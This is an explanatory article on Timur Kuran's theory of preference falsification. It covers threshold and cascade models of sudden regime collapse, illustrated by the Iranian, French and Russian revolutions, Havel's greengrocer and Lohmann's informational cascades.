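# Preference falsification and the sudden collapse of regimes that seemed accepted

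## What does it mean to hide a political preference?

Preference falsification means expressing a political position that differs from one's private view because of perceived pressure from others. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and later used it to explain why governments that look secure sometimes lose almost all their visible support within weeks. In his account, people who dislike a government tend to keep quiet, or even applaud, while the opposition seems weak. Their applause makes the government look strong, which gives others a reason to applaud too. If something persuades a few of them to stop, others may follow, and a population that looked loyal can turn hostile without many people having changed their minds. The best-known application is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, though Kuran meant the idea to cover any setting where people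 fear the consequences of saying what they want.

### Revolutions that almost nobody saw coming

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that a CIA study in September 1977 called Iran "an island of stability in a sea of turbulence" and judged the position of its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the agency took them for minor disturbances that the police could handle. Sixteen months later the Shah went into exile and the monarchy ended.

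Several US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Shah's fall. Two years before his exile, the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s" (Byrne 2019, *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*). In August 1978 the CIA held that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, and a month later the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah likely to stay in power for another ten years (Lim, *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*).

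Iranians were little better at foreseeing the revolution. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatic fringe, and the leaders of the country's pro-Soviet communist party agreed. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who directed the revolution from exile, said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, weeks before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would let Khomeini in when his French visa ran out in April.

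Khomeini's doubts are better evidence of a real surprise than the CIA's mistake, because he led the opposition and had every reason to want an accurate idea of its strength. The American analysts had poor sources and, according to their own agency, poor methods. *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979), an internal CIA review written mainly by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes an obvious intelligence failure by the National Foreign Assessment Center (NFAC), the agency's analytic branch. It traces part of the failure to missing information about how ordinary Iranians felt and how strongly, which nobody could give the analysts. That fits Kuran's theory well. But the review also points out that no paper from the period had focused on whether the regime could fall, and that the analysts had simply assumed the Shah would use force if the crisis became serious.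 Some of the surprise therefore came from misjudging the Shah's willingness to use force, not from hidden opposition.

Kuran also slightly overstates the case when he writes that the intelligence agencies expected the Shah to survive right up to the revolution. By early November 1978, about ten weeks before the Shah left Iran, the CIA had concluded that he might fall, and Byrne describes earlier embassy telegrams that took Khomeini's movement quite seriously.

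The two older revolutions in Kuran's paper also came as surprises. On the eve of the French Revolution of 1789, Louis XVI regarded the middle class, soon to be the backbone of the revolt, as his strongest base of support. Kuran takes this from the nineteenth-century historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who knew that the revolution had astonished the world but still called it the inevitable outcome of a long gestation. In Petrograd, then the capital of Russia, the British ambassador cabled home three days before the dynasty fell in 1917 that the day's disorders were "nothing serious". Even Lenin, speaking in Switzerland a few weeks earlier, had predicted that his own generation would be dead before the revolution came. Russia was the least complete surprise of the three, since an earlier revolution in 1905 and years of strikes had given everyone warning, but hardly anyone expected the capital's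 garrison to fall apart when it met the crowds.

Tocqueville's two statements raise the puzzle Kuran set out to solve. If a revolution is the natural result of powerful social forces, why do the people who lead it, suffer it and watch it not notice those forces? Kuran answers that opponents hide their views before the collapse, so observers don't know how much opposition exists. After the collapse, admitting old grievances becomes safe and often advantageous, so historians find evidence of discontent everywhere and can use it to support almost any explanation. Some writers, for instance, have traced the Iranian revolution to the fall in oil revenues after 1975. Kuran replies that Turkey, Brazil and India went through painful economic shocks in the same decade and had no revolution.

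Kuran acknowledges that this answer creates a difficulty for the theory. People who served a fallen regime have strong reasons to say they only pretended to support it, and those who were content may claim to have lost faith earlier than they did. Testimony exaggerates loyalty before a revolution and opposition after it. Kuran therefore admires Tocqueville for working almost entirely from documents written before 1789, such as the minutes of provincial assemblies and the government's confidential files.

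### Private and public preferences

Kuran defines a person's private preference as the political position he would take in a truly secret ballot, and his public preference as the position he shows to others. Preference falsification occurs when perceived pressure makes the two differ. The ballot is hypothetical, and it must be truly secret because a voter who suspects that officials can read his paper is still choosing what to show them.

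In Iran, for example, most politically significant people rushed to join Rastakhiz, a party the Shah founded about four years before the revolution. Many of them resented having to join, according to accounts that appeared after the Shah's fall and that deserve the suspicion just described. Some senior bureaucrats also disapproved of the Shah's lavish celebrations of the Persian monarchy's 2,500th anniversary, but said so only to family and close friends.

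The pressure to hide a preference can come from social disapproval as well as from the police. Talking to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gives the examples of a gay person who stays in the closet and an intellectual who hides his approval of a theory for fear of ridicule. He also stresses that people dislike pretending, some much more than others. This discomfort gives them a reason to stop, which is why the gap between what they want and what they show can become a political force.

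Kuran defines private opinion as the distribution of private preferences across a whole society, and public opinion as the distribution of public preferences. In everyday speech, public opinion usually means whatever pollsters find. Under Kuran's definitions, a survey measures private opinion if respondents trust its anonymity, but public opinion if they believe the person questioning them is an informer. When the two distributions are far apart, a government can have near-unanimous support in public and lose badly in a secret vote.

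To hide a political preference convincingly, people usually have to hide some of what they know as well. A factory manager who wants to seem enthusiastic about central planning cannot describe the shortages he sees at work, so he keeps quiet about them or reports that all is well. Kuran calls this misrepresentation of what one knows, under the same kind of pressure, knowledge falsification. It does a different kind of damage because it deprives listeners of facts. A younger generation that has never heard the case against a system may come to support it sincerely.

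### The greengrocer's sign

The best-known description of this behaviour predates Kuran's theory. *The Power of the Powerless*, a 1978 essay by Václav Havel, a Czech playwright and dissident who later became his country's president, describes the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop who puts a sign in his window with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" The enterprise headquarters sent him the sign along with the vegetables. In Havel's account, the man is not trying to share his ideals with the public, and his customers do not read the slogan. He displays it because he always has, because everyone does, and because refusing could bring trouble. Through it he tells his superiors and possible informers that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace.

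Havel argues that a slogan nobody reads still has an effect, because thousands of them form a "panorama" of daily life. This panorama reminds people where they live, what everyone else is doing and what they must do too. Each shopkeeper who puts up a sign out of caution adds to the pressure on others to do the same. If the greengrocer takes his down, he loses his post and part of his pay, and his children's chances of higher education suffer. Most of those who punish him bear him no ill will, but act because others expect it of them and because they would otherwise fall under suspicion themselves.

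The greengrocer may not be falsifying a preference, because four shop managers could display the same sign for four different reasons. The first would vote against the ruling party in a secret ballot, so he is a falsifier in Kuran's sense. The second finds politics tedious and would hand in a blank ballot. Her sign makes the regime look more popular than it is, but it hides no opposition, and she would throw it away if all pressure vanished. The third is a convinced communist who would have painted the slogan himself if headquarters had not sent one. The fourth thinks it right to do his part and displays the sign willingly, much as many people pay their taxes, although the authorities would punish him if he refused. Political scientists call this quasi-voluntary compliance. The threat of punishment matters to him mainly because it reassures him that other people will do their part as well.

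Anyone who counts signs from the pavement will count all four shopkeepers as supporters. A rebellion would probably draw only the falsifier out early, so the government's safety depends on what share of the people displaying signs are falsifiers, which can't be seen from the street. Havel's description falls somewhere between falsification and apathy, since he assumes that the overwhelming majority of shopkeepers never think about the slogans. To argue that something lies beneath the indifference, he imagines headquarters sending a sign that reads "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", which the greengrocer would be ashamed to display. That seems right, and it shows that the greengrocer knows on some level why he complies, but it doesn't show how he would vote.

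Readers also often confuse preference falsification, which is misrepresenting one's own views, with pluralistic ignorance, which is misjudging what others privately think. The two frequently occur together, because when shopkeepers all display insincere signs of support for a government, each will suppose that the others are sincere. Either can exist without the other. People may misread one another because nobody talks about politics. And even where everybody knows that everybody hates the government, people may still march in its parades because they fear its police.

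### Thresholds, cascades and common knowledge

Kuran, then at the University of Southern California, developed his theory of such behaviour over eight years. In two 1987 articles, "Chameleon voters and public choice" and "Preference falsification, policy continuity and collective conservatism", he argued that in ordinary politics a widely disliked policy can appear popular, and so survive, because its opponents hide their dislike. In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall opened, his paper on France, Russia and Iran extended the argument to revolutions. In *Now out of Never* (1991) he applied it to Eastern Europe, whose people, he wrote, had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) added India's caste system and affirmative action in the United States as cases.

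The theory centres on each person's threshold, the share of other people who must openly oppose the regime before that person will. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing the book, describes all three of its cases as examples of people's reluctance to express a position unless others do too. Thresholds differ because people differ in courage, in how much they have to lose and in how much pretending bothers them. A few will protest alone, many will join a crowd once it is large enough to hide in, and some will never protest.

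A cascade is a chain in which each person's open opposition brings out others who were waiting for more company or more information. Kuran explained to Mounk why a would-be first protester cannot tell whether one will start. He does not know whether his example will embolden a second person, and the second does not know about a third. There may be no fourth, in which case the regime arrests three people and the country stays quiet. In Tunisia, by Kuran's count, dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did so and set off the Arab Spring. His case was filmed, and enough Tunisians identified with him. The level of discontent alone could not have predicted this, since two equally unhappy countries may have thresholds for joining a protest arranged so that one protest spreads and the other dies out. Kuran's formal model describes how the arrangement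 determines the outcome.

Besides waiting for company on the street, people want to know what others know. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a much stronger condition than being widely known. Suppose every shopkeeper on the greengrocer's street detests the slogan and has guessed that the others do too. Each may still leave his sign up, because he cannot tell whether the others have guessed the same about him, and therefore whether they would expect him to join them if they took theirs down.

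Havel compares the greengrocer who rebels to the person who says that the emperor is naked. The crowd in the folk tale can already see this, but they hear the shout together, so each person knows that the others have heard it too. A full square or a live broadcast can create this common knowledge in an afternoon, while many private conversations between trusted friends may never do so. It settles a shopkeeper's doubts about his neighbours, but it does not remove the police, so shopkeepers who all dislike the regime may still reasonably leave their signs up.

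## How can a regime with near-unanimous public support fall in days?

The answer lies in how people's thresholds are spread, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they join in. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

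If the person with threshold 1 is replaced with another whose threshold is 2, the first man still breaks his window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. Although the two crowds differ in only one member out of a hundred, Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on while a demented troublemaker broke a window.

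The rule behind both outcomes is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next moment is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. Growth stops when F(r) = r, because by then everyone whom the present rioters could bring in has already joined. Crowds with the same average threshold can stop at very different points. Granovetter took crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25, spread the thresholds around that average in a bell curve, and varied only how widely they spread. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, the riot ended with six people or fewer. Just beyond that value it took in nearly everybody. He could find no sociological reason for the jump, which comes from the arithmetic alone.

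Kuran reasoned about governments with short lists of thresholds in *Now out of Never*. Take a country of ten equally influential citizens with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a country of ten citizens, one opposes the regime openly. Two more would join if opposition reached 20 percent, but neither will join before the other, so opposition stays at 10 percent and the country looks loyal. Suppose one of those two has a bad experience with the authorities, and her threshold for joining falls from 20 percent to 10. She joins the lone dissident, which raises opposition to 20 percent. The other then joins, and each new opponent brings opposition to the next person's threshold. Opposition stops at 90 percent because the tenth citizen will never join. The average threshold has fallen only from 47 percent to 46.

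The same bad week would have mattered much less if one other citizen had been slightly more cautious. With thresholds of 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100, lowering the 20 to 10 raises opposition only to 20 percent, because everyone else needs at least 30 percent before joining. Nobody in either country could have told the two countries apart beforehand, because one person in ten was protesting in both. In the first country, though, the two citizens with thresholds of 20 could have started the cascade with their thresholds unchanged, if each had known about the other and they had agreed to protest together.

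### What a person gains by taking sides

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and studied only their consequences, while Kuran's 1989 model derives the thresholds from what people want and what they stand to lose.

He represents every possible political order as a number between 0 and 1, much as people place whole programmes on a line from left to right. The governing party advocates 0 and the opposition advocates 1, and neither will budge. Everyone outside the two leaderships declares a public preference, y, somewhere on the same line. Kuran calls the weighted average of these declarations collective sentiment:

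Y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The weights add up to 1 and measure influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital has a larger weight than a peasant in a remote region. When Y is 0, the government can do as it likes. As Y rises, the government has to make larger concessions, and above 0.5 the opposition dominates. Kuran calls a sudden shift of more than 0.5 a revolution. Because the average is weighted, a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

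Each person chooses the declaration that gives the highest total of two things:

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

The first term, R, is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that follow from being known to hold position y. The second, N, is what the person gains from integrity. It is largest when his declaration matches his private preference, x, and shrinks as the two move apart. Kuran leaves out how much the person would enjoy living under one order rather than the other, because a single declaration hardly affects which order prevails, so he has little reason to risk prison for that effect.

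The reward for siding with either party grows with the number of people already on its side, since supporters give each other company, protection and a sense of importance. Kuran assumes that independents get no reputational reward and that, for simplicity, everybody does better by joining one party or the other. If Sᵉ is the share of support that people expect the opposition to have, a person then compares two sums:

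siding with the government: R₀(1 − Sᵉ) + N(1 − x)

siding with the opposition: R₁(Sᵉ) + N(x)

In an invented example, supporting the government is worth 1.6 plus its expected share of public support, and supporting the opposition is worth 0.2 plus its expected share. Integrity is worth 2 to someone who declares exactly what he wants and nothing to someone who declares the opposite. A woman whose private preference is 1 wants everything the opposition wants. If she expects nobody else to oppose the government, applauding gives her 1.6 + 1 + 0 = 2.6 and protesting gives her 0.2 + 0 + 2 = 2.2, so she applauds. Her threshold is 20 percent, the expected opposition share at which the two sums are equal. A man with a private preference of 0.8 has a threshold of 60 percent, and someone exactly halfway between the parties would never protest.

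The integrity term distinguishes Kuran's model from an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join a revolution as soon as they stand to gain more by joining than by staying out. Under Tullock's theory, a devoted monarchist would have changed sides at the same time as anyone else facing the same rewards and risks. Kuran points out that the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and that some held out at great risk even after he had gone. His model explains this because it treats pretending to oppose the Shah as hardest for those who most wanted him.

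### Where support comes to rest

For each expected level of opposition there is a private preference at which a person is indifferent between the two sides. People above that point oppose the government and people below it support the government. Kuran calls this dividing line the threshold function, x(Sᵉ). It slopes downwards, since a person needs less private sympathy for the opposition when he expects more company. He then writes g(x) for the weighted share of people whose private preferences lie above x. The share that actually opposes the government is therefore

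S = g(x(Sᵉ))

This is Granovetter's rule in another form, because g(x(Sᵉ)) is simply the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than Sᵉ.

Kuran's first example is a country where half the people have private preferences between 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose everyone there came to expect the opposition to hold 70 percent of support. Only the 20 percent with private preferences above 0.5 would join. People would see that they had overestimated the movement and lower their expectations, some of the 20 percent would lose their nerve, and opposition would fall back to zero. Zero is the only equilibrium in this country, meaning the only level at which people's expectations turn out to be correct and nobody has a reason to change sides. No rumour or demonstration can therefore bring down the government.

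Other countries have several equilibria. In one of Kuran's examples, support for the opposition has equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 0.8. If people expect support below 0.5, fewer join than expected and support falls to zero. If they expect support between 0.5 and 0.8, more join than expected and support climbs to 0.8. The equilibria at 0 and 0.8 are stable because small disturbances around them die out, while the one at 0.5 is an unstable tipping point. As long as expectations stay at zero, this country shows the same unanimous loyalty as the safe one.

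### Revolutionary potential

Kuran measures how much hidden danger such a country contains. Let S⁻ be the share of open opposition in the status quo, S⁺ the share at the alternative stable equilibrium, and S⁻⁺ the tipping point between them. Revolutionary potential is

S* = [d(S⁻, S⁺) − d(S⁻, S⁻⁺)] / D

where d is the distance between two shares and D is the largest shift possible. The potential is high when a revolution would be large and the push needed to start it would be small. Kuran worked it out for six cases.

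| Open opposition now | Tipping point | Alternative stable equilibrium | Potential | What the case means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 | Most people lean towards the government, and no surge in expectations can last. |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Private preferences have moved towards the opposition, but people must expect half of all support to shift before a cascade can feed itself. |
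| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Opposing the government has also become more rewarding. Expectations just above a fifth lead to unanimous opposition. |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | Private preferences have moved further, and a fifth of the country now wants exactly what the opposition wants. Everyone is still loyal in public. |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | Most people lean towards the government, as in the safe country, but opposing it pays much better. A few oppose it openly and the rest stay loyal. |
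| 1 | none | none | 0 | Universal loyalty is no longer an equilibrium, so the cascade has run its course and everyone publicly backs the opposition. |

In every case with a tipping point, the potential equals the alternative equilibrium minus the tipping point. The ten-citizen country above has a potential of about 0.7, since it would tip at 20 percent and settle at 90. The measure is rough, because it gives the same 0.3 to a country where a push of 0.1 would bring a shift of 0.4 and to one where a push of 0.5 would bring a shift of 0.8, although the first would be far easier to tip. It also doesn't measure how likely a push is, so a country could stay at 0.8 for decades.

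The equations don't set how long a cascade takes. People need only enough time to see who else has come out, which can be a few hours in a capital city with crowds in the streets. In Petrograd the crowds brought down the dynasty within four days.

### What can start the cascade

Expectations alone can start a cascade if the potential for one already exists. In the country with a tipping point of 0.2, it is enough for people to become convinced that more than a fifth of the country will side with the opposition, even if that belief is false at first. On 23 February 1917, the streets of Petrograd filled with residents queuing for bread because of rumours of a shortage, some of the 20,000 workers locked out of a large factory, hundreds of off-duty soldiers looking for distraction, and women workers who had left their jobs early to march for Women's Day. Many of these people had not gone out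 to oppose the Tsar, but anyone looking at the crowd would have raised their estimate of how many people opposed him.

Political leaders can deliberately raise people's expectations of how large the opposition is. Ordinary citizens rarely find out how many others share their grievances, since polling a country is expensive and most of the benefit would go to other people. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations so that Iranians could see the opposition's size. He focused particularly on the Shah's army of 700,000, because soldiers carry far more weight in collective sentiment than civilians. He told his followers that the soldiers were their brothers and that they should appeal to the soldiers' hearts even under fire. He also seems to have understood that agitation at the wrong time would achieve little. In 1974 he turned down an offer from Iraq's president to overthrow the Shah together,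 replying that there was a right time for everything.

Changes in the payoff from taking sides can build up the potential for collapse over years, and they can also trigger the collapse itself. The payoff shifts when a foreign backer funds the opposition, when the government loses the means to punish, or when people start to fear what a victorious opposition will do to those who stayed loyal. Kuran thinks this last fear drew growing numbers of Iranian officials into the strikes. All these changes shift the threshold function, so people will join the opposition when fewer others have. If it shifts far enough, universal loyalty stops being an equilibrium, and a cascade begins even though nobody expected one.

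In the model, growing hatred of a government can prepare a revolution but cannot set one off. The woman in the numerical example already wants everything the opposition wants, but she won't publicly support it until she expects 20 percent of support to go to it. If every citizen came to feel exactly as she does, every threshold would be 20 percent and everyone would go on applauding the government. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal to the same effect: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." A hungry villager also has to believe that revolting will help him, and if he revolts alone, he will probably be beaten and stay hungry.

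Kuran uses this result against two popular explanations of revolution. Marxists traced revolutions to changes in how societies produce things, and other social scientists traced them to frustrated economic hopes. He argues that both assume widespread discontent automatically turns into revolt. He cites a study by sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

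The result is less general than it sounds, however. It holds because Kuran starts from a country in which even the most hostile citizen would not protest alone. If a few people are already protesting, more discontent can bring the whole country into open opposition. The citizen whose bad week lowered her threshold from 20 to 10 percent may only have come to dislike the regime more, and that was enough because someone was already protesting for her to join. Most real dictatorships have at least a handful of open dissidents. Kuran is still right that the effect of discontent depends on how many people already protest openly and how many are nearly ready to join them.

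### Why a bad government is in danger when it reforms

Tocqueville observed that revolutions often come when a long-oppressive government relaxes its pressure, and wrote that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" is when it tries to reform. The French Revolution drew much of its strength from districts near Paris where peasants had long had more freedom and security than elsewhere. If oppression itself caused revolt, we would expect those districts to have been the quietest.

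Kuran's model accounts for the pattern. In the numerical example, suppose the government cuts back its rewards and punishments, so that siding with it is worth 1.0 plus its share of support, down from 1.6 plus that share. The woman with a private preference of 1 now gets 2.0 from applauding and 2.2 from protesting, so she protests alone. The man with a private preference of 0.8 will now join once 30 percent of the public is protesting, down from 60 percent. Nobody likes the government any less than before, and some people may be grateful for the reform, but protest has begun and others need less encouragement to join. Freer speech also lets people hear how many others are unhappy, so they expect the opposition to be larger.

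In the late 1970s, the Shah of Iran took a risk by giving the press more freedom and allowing open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. He wanted to get ahead of US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign without appearing to yield to it. He then hesitated to use force against the crowds, perhaps because cancer treatment had affected his judgement, and people took his hesitation for weakness.

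A government that relaxes its controls may not be able to recover by restoring them. Suppose the country with a tipping point of 0.2 loosens them until universal loyalty breaks down, then restores them all when open opposition has reached 30 percent. The tipping point returns to 0.2, but opposition has already passed it and will keep growing. To recover, the government would need to be harsher than it was before it relaxed. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2018) describes the same feature in economies, ecosystems and protests, which jump to a new state at one level of pressure and return only when the pressure has gone back well past that level.

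Kuran's evidence for Tocqueville's rule is weaker than his explanation of it. He looks at France and Iran because they had revolutions, which leaves out governments that loosened their grip and survived. His model also leaves little room for a reform that wins people over, because it fixes the governing party's programme at 0. Kuran defends this by saying that nobody believes sudden conversions. The Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers in 1978, but Iranians would hardly have believed an overnight promise to rule by fundamentalist Islam. This defence is convincing for the last months of a regime, but much less so for a government that begins to reform ten years earlier.

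### What the model leaves out

The fixed programmes are one of several simplifications in the model. Politics has a single dimension, and there are only two parties to join. Everyone expects the same level of opposition and responds to pressure in the same way, so thresholds differ only because private preferences do, not because some people are braver or have less to lose. Citizens must also take a side, so the model leaves out people who don't care about politics and would rather abstain. And people respond only to the size of the opposition, whereas in rival models, such as the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's, they also learn from a protest how bad the government is.

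Kuran and Granovetter both begin by assuming that everyone can see everyone else. Granovetter then relaxed this assumption. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50 percent is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. Among strangers, he would stay out. But if he knows 20 people there, 15 of them are rioting, and he gives friends double weight, his count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins in. When Granovetter's colleague simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, usually only one person rioted, because the chain that brought in all 100 people depended on everyone watching everyone. In a real country, a cascade has to spread among people who see different parts of it, and a government can exploit this by keeping cities, workplaces or barracks apart.

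Threshold models also assume that people respond with unrealistic precision. Someone with a threshold of 20 percent never acts at 19 percent and always acts at 20. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Macy and Evtushenko gave simulated people a small chance of acting before their thresholds were met or failing to act afterwards, with an average error rate of 3 percent. They simulated crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and the critical spread of 12.2. When thresholds were exact, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people made errors, every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps. The errors also started cascades in crowds with too few natural instigators. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse.

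Their finding implies that if a few people occasionally act rashly, a country with a low tipping point does not need a Khomeini or a bread rumour to set off a revolt. This makes Kuran's idea of revolutionary potential a better guide to a country's fate, but it also means that private discontent matters more than he allows. In his cases, a further rise in discontent lowered the tipping point from 0.2 to 0.15, which a chance outburst can reach more easily. Macy and Evtushenko found that errors made outcomes little more predictable in groups of ten, so chance may still decide what happens in a small ruling circle.

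### Why the collapse looks inevitable afterwards

Revolutions can seem inevitable in hindsight partly because people give slanted testimony afterwards. Similarly, after an election, more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. A historian who trusts such testimony may conclude that a revolution was bound to happen when it actually depended on a bread rumour and a factory lockout.

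Kuran adds two habits of mind that would mislead historians even if the testimony were honest. First, people judge by the information that comes most easily to mind, and a revolution makes whatever fits it easier to notice. Marxist historians who knew that the Tsar fell in 1917 saw the strikes of the preceding decades as a growing workers' movement. They tended to overlook that strikes were far rarer in the decade before the revolution than in the one before that, and that the war had brought a wave of support for the Tsar. Second, people who know how something turned out overestimate what they and others could have foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found this in experiments, where training reduced the error but did not remove it.

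People also expect large events to have large causes. A ruler's hesitation or a badly trained garrison seems too small to explain a revolution, so they look for something like a change in class structure or a collapse in living standards. When one country has a revolution and its neighbour does not, scholars search for a large difference between the two. But in the ten-citizen countries above, a difference in one person's threshold accounted for the entire gap between 90 percent and 20 percent.

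This argument is a reason to be careful with Kuran's explanation too. He can attribute any surprising collapse to hidden opposition, and it is hard to show that hidden opposition was absent. But he can fairly claim that surprise is to be expected under his model, while theories that trace revolutions to large, visible causes leave it unexplained.

### Why new regimes turn on their own supporters

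Revolutionary governments often persecute people who helped bring them to power. The French revolutionaries sent Danton and Robespierre to the guillotine, and Stalin killed almost all of Lenin's closest comrades. In Iran the Islamic government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives marching against the Shah. It also closed the universities for two years while professors rewrote their courses, and made criticism of Islam punishable under the constitution.

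On Kuran's account, many people who join a revolution do not want what it brings. When everyone ends up publicly backing the opposition, some of those supporters have private preferences close to 0, the old government's end of the scale. They joined because it had become dangerous or lonely not to. The new rulers cannot tell them from true believers by looking at the crowd, just as the old rulers could not tell loyal subjects from people waiting for others to protest first. The new rulers have also just seen a government lose its support within weeks, so they have reason to fear that a counter-revolution would grow as fast if they let one begin. Kuran's formula also applies to the new order, which is now the status quo.

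Iran's new rulers had grounds for this fear. The crowds that marched against the Shah included clerics and Westernised intellectuals, communists and wealthy industrialists, and women with and without the chador. Many had prospered under the Shah and had a great deal to lose from clerical rule. The clergy disagreed among themselves, and Ayatollah Shariatmadari, who opposed key parts of Khomeini's programme, was under house arrest by 1982. Almost as soon as the new regime took power, the leftist Mojahedin party began organising strikes and demonstrations, hoping to set off the kind of cascade that had just brought down the monarchy.

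Hidden dissent is probably not the whole reason for such purges. Danton and Robespierre were open rivals for power, and a rival who disagrees in public is not falsifying his preferences. Stalin killed the old Bolsheviks mostly in the later 1930s, nearly twenty years after the Tsar fell, when the memory of that collapse was a weaker motive than it would have been in 1920. Kuran's explanation fits Iran better, where the persecution began at once and reached ordinary marchers as well as leaders.

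## When a crowd grows, has it changed what people want, what they know or what they dare?

Kuran's explanation of revolutionary purges assumes that the Iranians who marched against the Shah wanted much the same things after the revolution as before it. In his 1989 model, each citizen's private preference is a fixed number, and a cascade only reveals those numbers. Some scholars argue instead that the size of a crowd teaches people how bad their government is. Others think people already know this, and that a crowd solves the problem that nobody wants to go first. Several scholars who have interviewed people from such countries doubt that most of them had a settled preference to reveal.

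One way to separate these views is to imagine a whole country voting in a truly secret ballot on the night before the first demonstration, and again a month later, when the regime is about to fall.

| Account | What the growing crowd changes | Result of the later secret ballot | News that would bring people out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuran | How dangerous and lonely it is to dissent | The same | Many others are already dissenting |
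| Lohmann | What people believe about the regime | More votes against it, if turnout beat expectations | More people than expected have reason to protest |
| Coordination | What people expect of one another | The same | Anything that everybody hears at once and knows that everybody has heard |
| Preferences formed in the events | What people want | Different, and many people could hardly have answered the earlier ballot | The experience of taking part, or of watching others do so |

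No country holds such a pair of ballots, so scholars rely on weaker evidence, such as who marched first, how people reacted to a disappointing turnout, and what they wrote at the time. Even perfect ballots would not distinguish Kuran's account from the coordination account, because in both, what people want stays the same. Kuran usually assumes that citizens underestimate how many of their neighbours dislike the regime, although his equations don't require it. In a pure coordination problem, people can know exactly how disliked the regime is and still stay at home.

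### What a turnout tells the people who stayed at home

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, treats each demonstration as a source of information about the government. Every citizen has some experience of the regime, but one person's experience is weak evidence. A woman whose local clinic has no medicine can't tell whether she is unlucky or whether other clinics have the same problem. If she joins a protest, everyone who sees the crowd learns a little about her experience. Lohmann argues that the forty-two Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 undermined the East German government by making this scattered information public.

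In an invented town called Alba, 1,000 extremists will protest under any regime. Another 10,000 moderates will protest only if the regime has treated them badly. A tolerable regime would have mistreated 10 percent of the moderates and a rotten one 40 percent, and nobody knows which kind they have. Turnout will therefore be 2,000 under a tolerable regime and 5,000 under a rotten one. If 5,000 people appear, the 6,000 moderates who stayed at home learn that the regime is worse than their own experience suggested, and some of them may come next time.

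The neighbouring town of Borg differs only in having 4,000 extremists. Its turnout will be 5,000 under a tolerable regime and 8,000 under a rotten one, so a march of 5,000 in Borg is good news for the government. People who thought the two kinds of regime equally likely would have expected an average of 3,500 marchers in Alba and 6,500 in Borg, so a crowd of 5,000 is larger than expected in Alba and smaller than expected in Borg. Lohmann therefore holds that the political effect of a protest depends on the gap between actual and expected turnout. A few hundred people can weaken a regime if everyone expected none, and a movement can collapse straight after a huge march if people had expected a bigger one.

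The two towns also show why moderates count for more than extremists. Extremists turn up under either kind of regime, so onlookers discount them. Onlookers learn only from the turnout of people whose decision to protest depends on how the regime has treated them. The Shah reasoned as Lohmann's onlookers do when he attributed the 1978 demonstrations to a fanatic fringe, but he was wrong about who was in the crowd.

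Lohmann's larger aim was to reconcile two views of mass protest, which her later survey, *Collective Action Cascades* (2000), contrasts. Economic theory predicts that few people will protest, since each gains by leaving the risk to others, while observers often describe crowds as excitable and erratic. If turnout conveys information, level-headed people can form erratic crowds, because each march changes what they can infer from the next.

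Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, apply a related idea to France's Yellow Vests, who began protesting in 2018. In their theory, social media reveals both how many people might protest and what proportion of the protesters are radicals. Learning how many might protest helps to build a broad movement, but social media also helps the radicals to organise violence, which drives the moderates away.

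Extremists can sometimes reveal through violence how widely a government is hated. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a small revolutionary group that carries out attacks before the public decides whether to rise. The amount of violence depends on the group's effort, on luck and on how much the population hates the government, because guerrillas need shelter, recruits and information from the people around them. Citizens can estimate how hard the group will try. If the attacks then go better than expected, citizens infer that many of their neighbours are helping, and become readier to rise themselves. Attacks that go worse than expected discourage them. In both cases citizens' own views of the government stay the same, and only their estimates of other people's views change.

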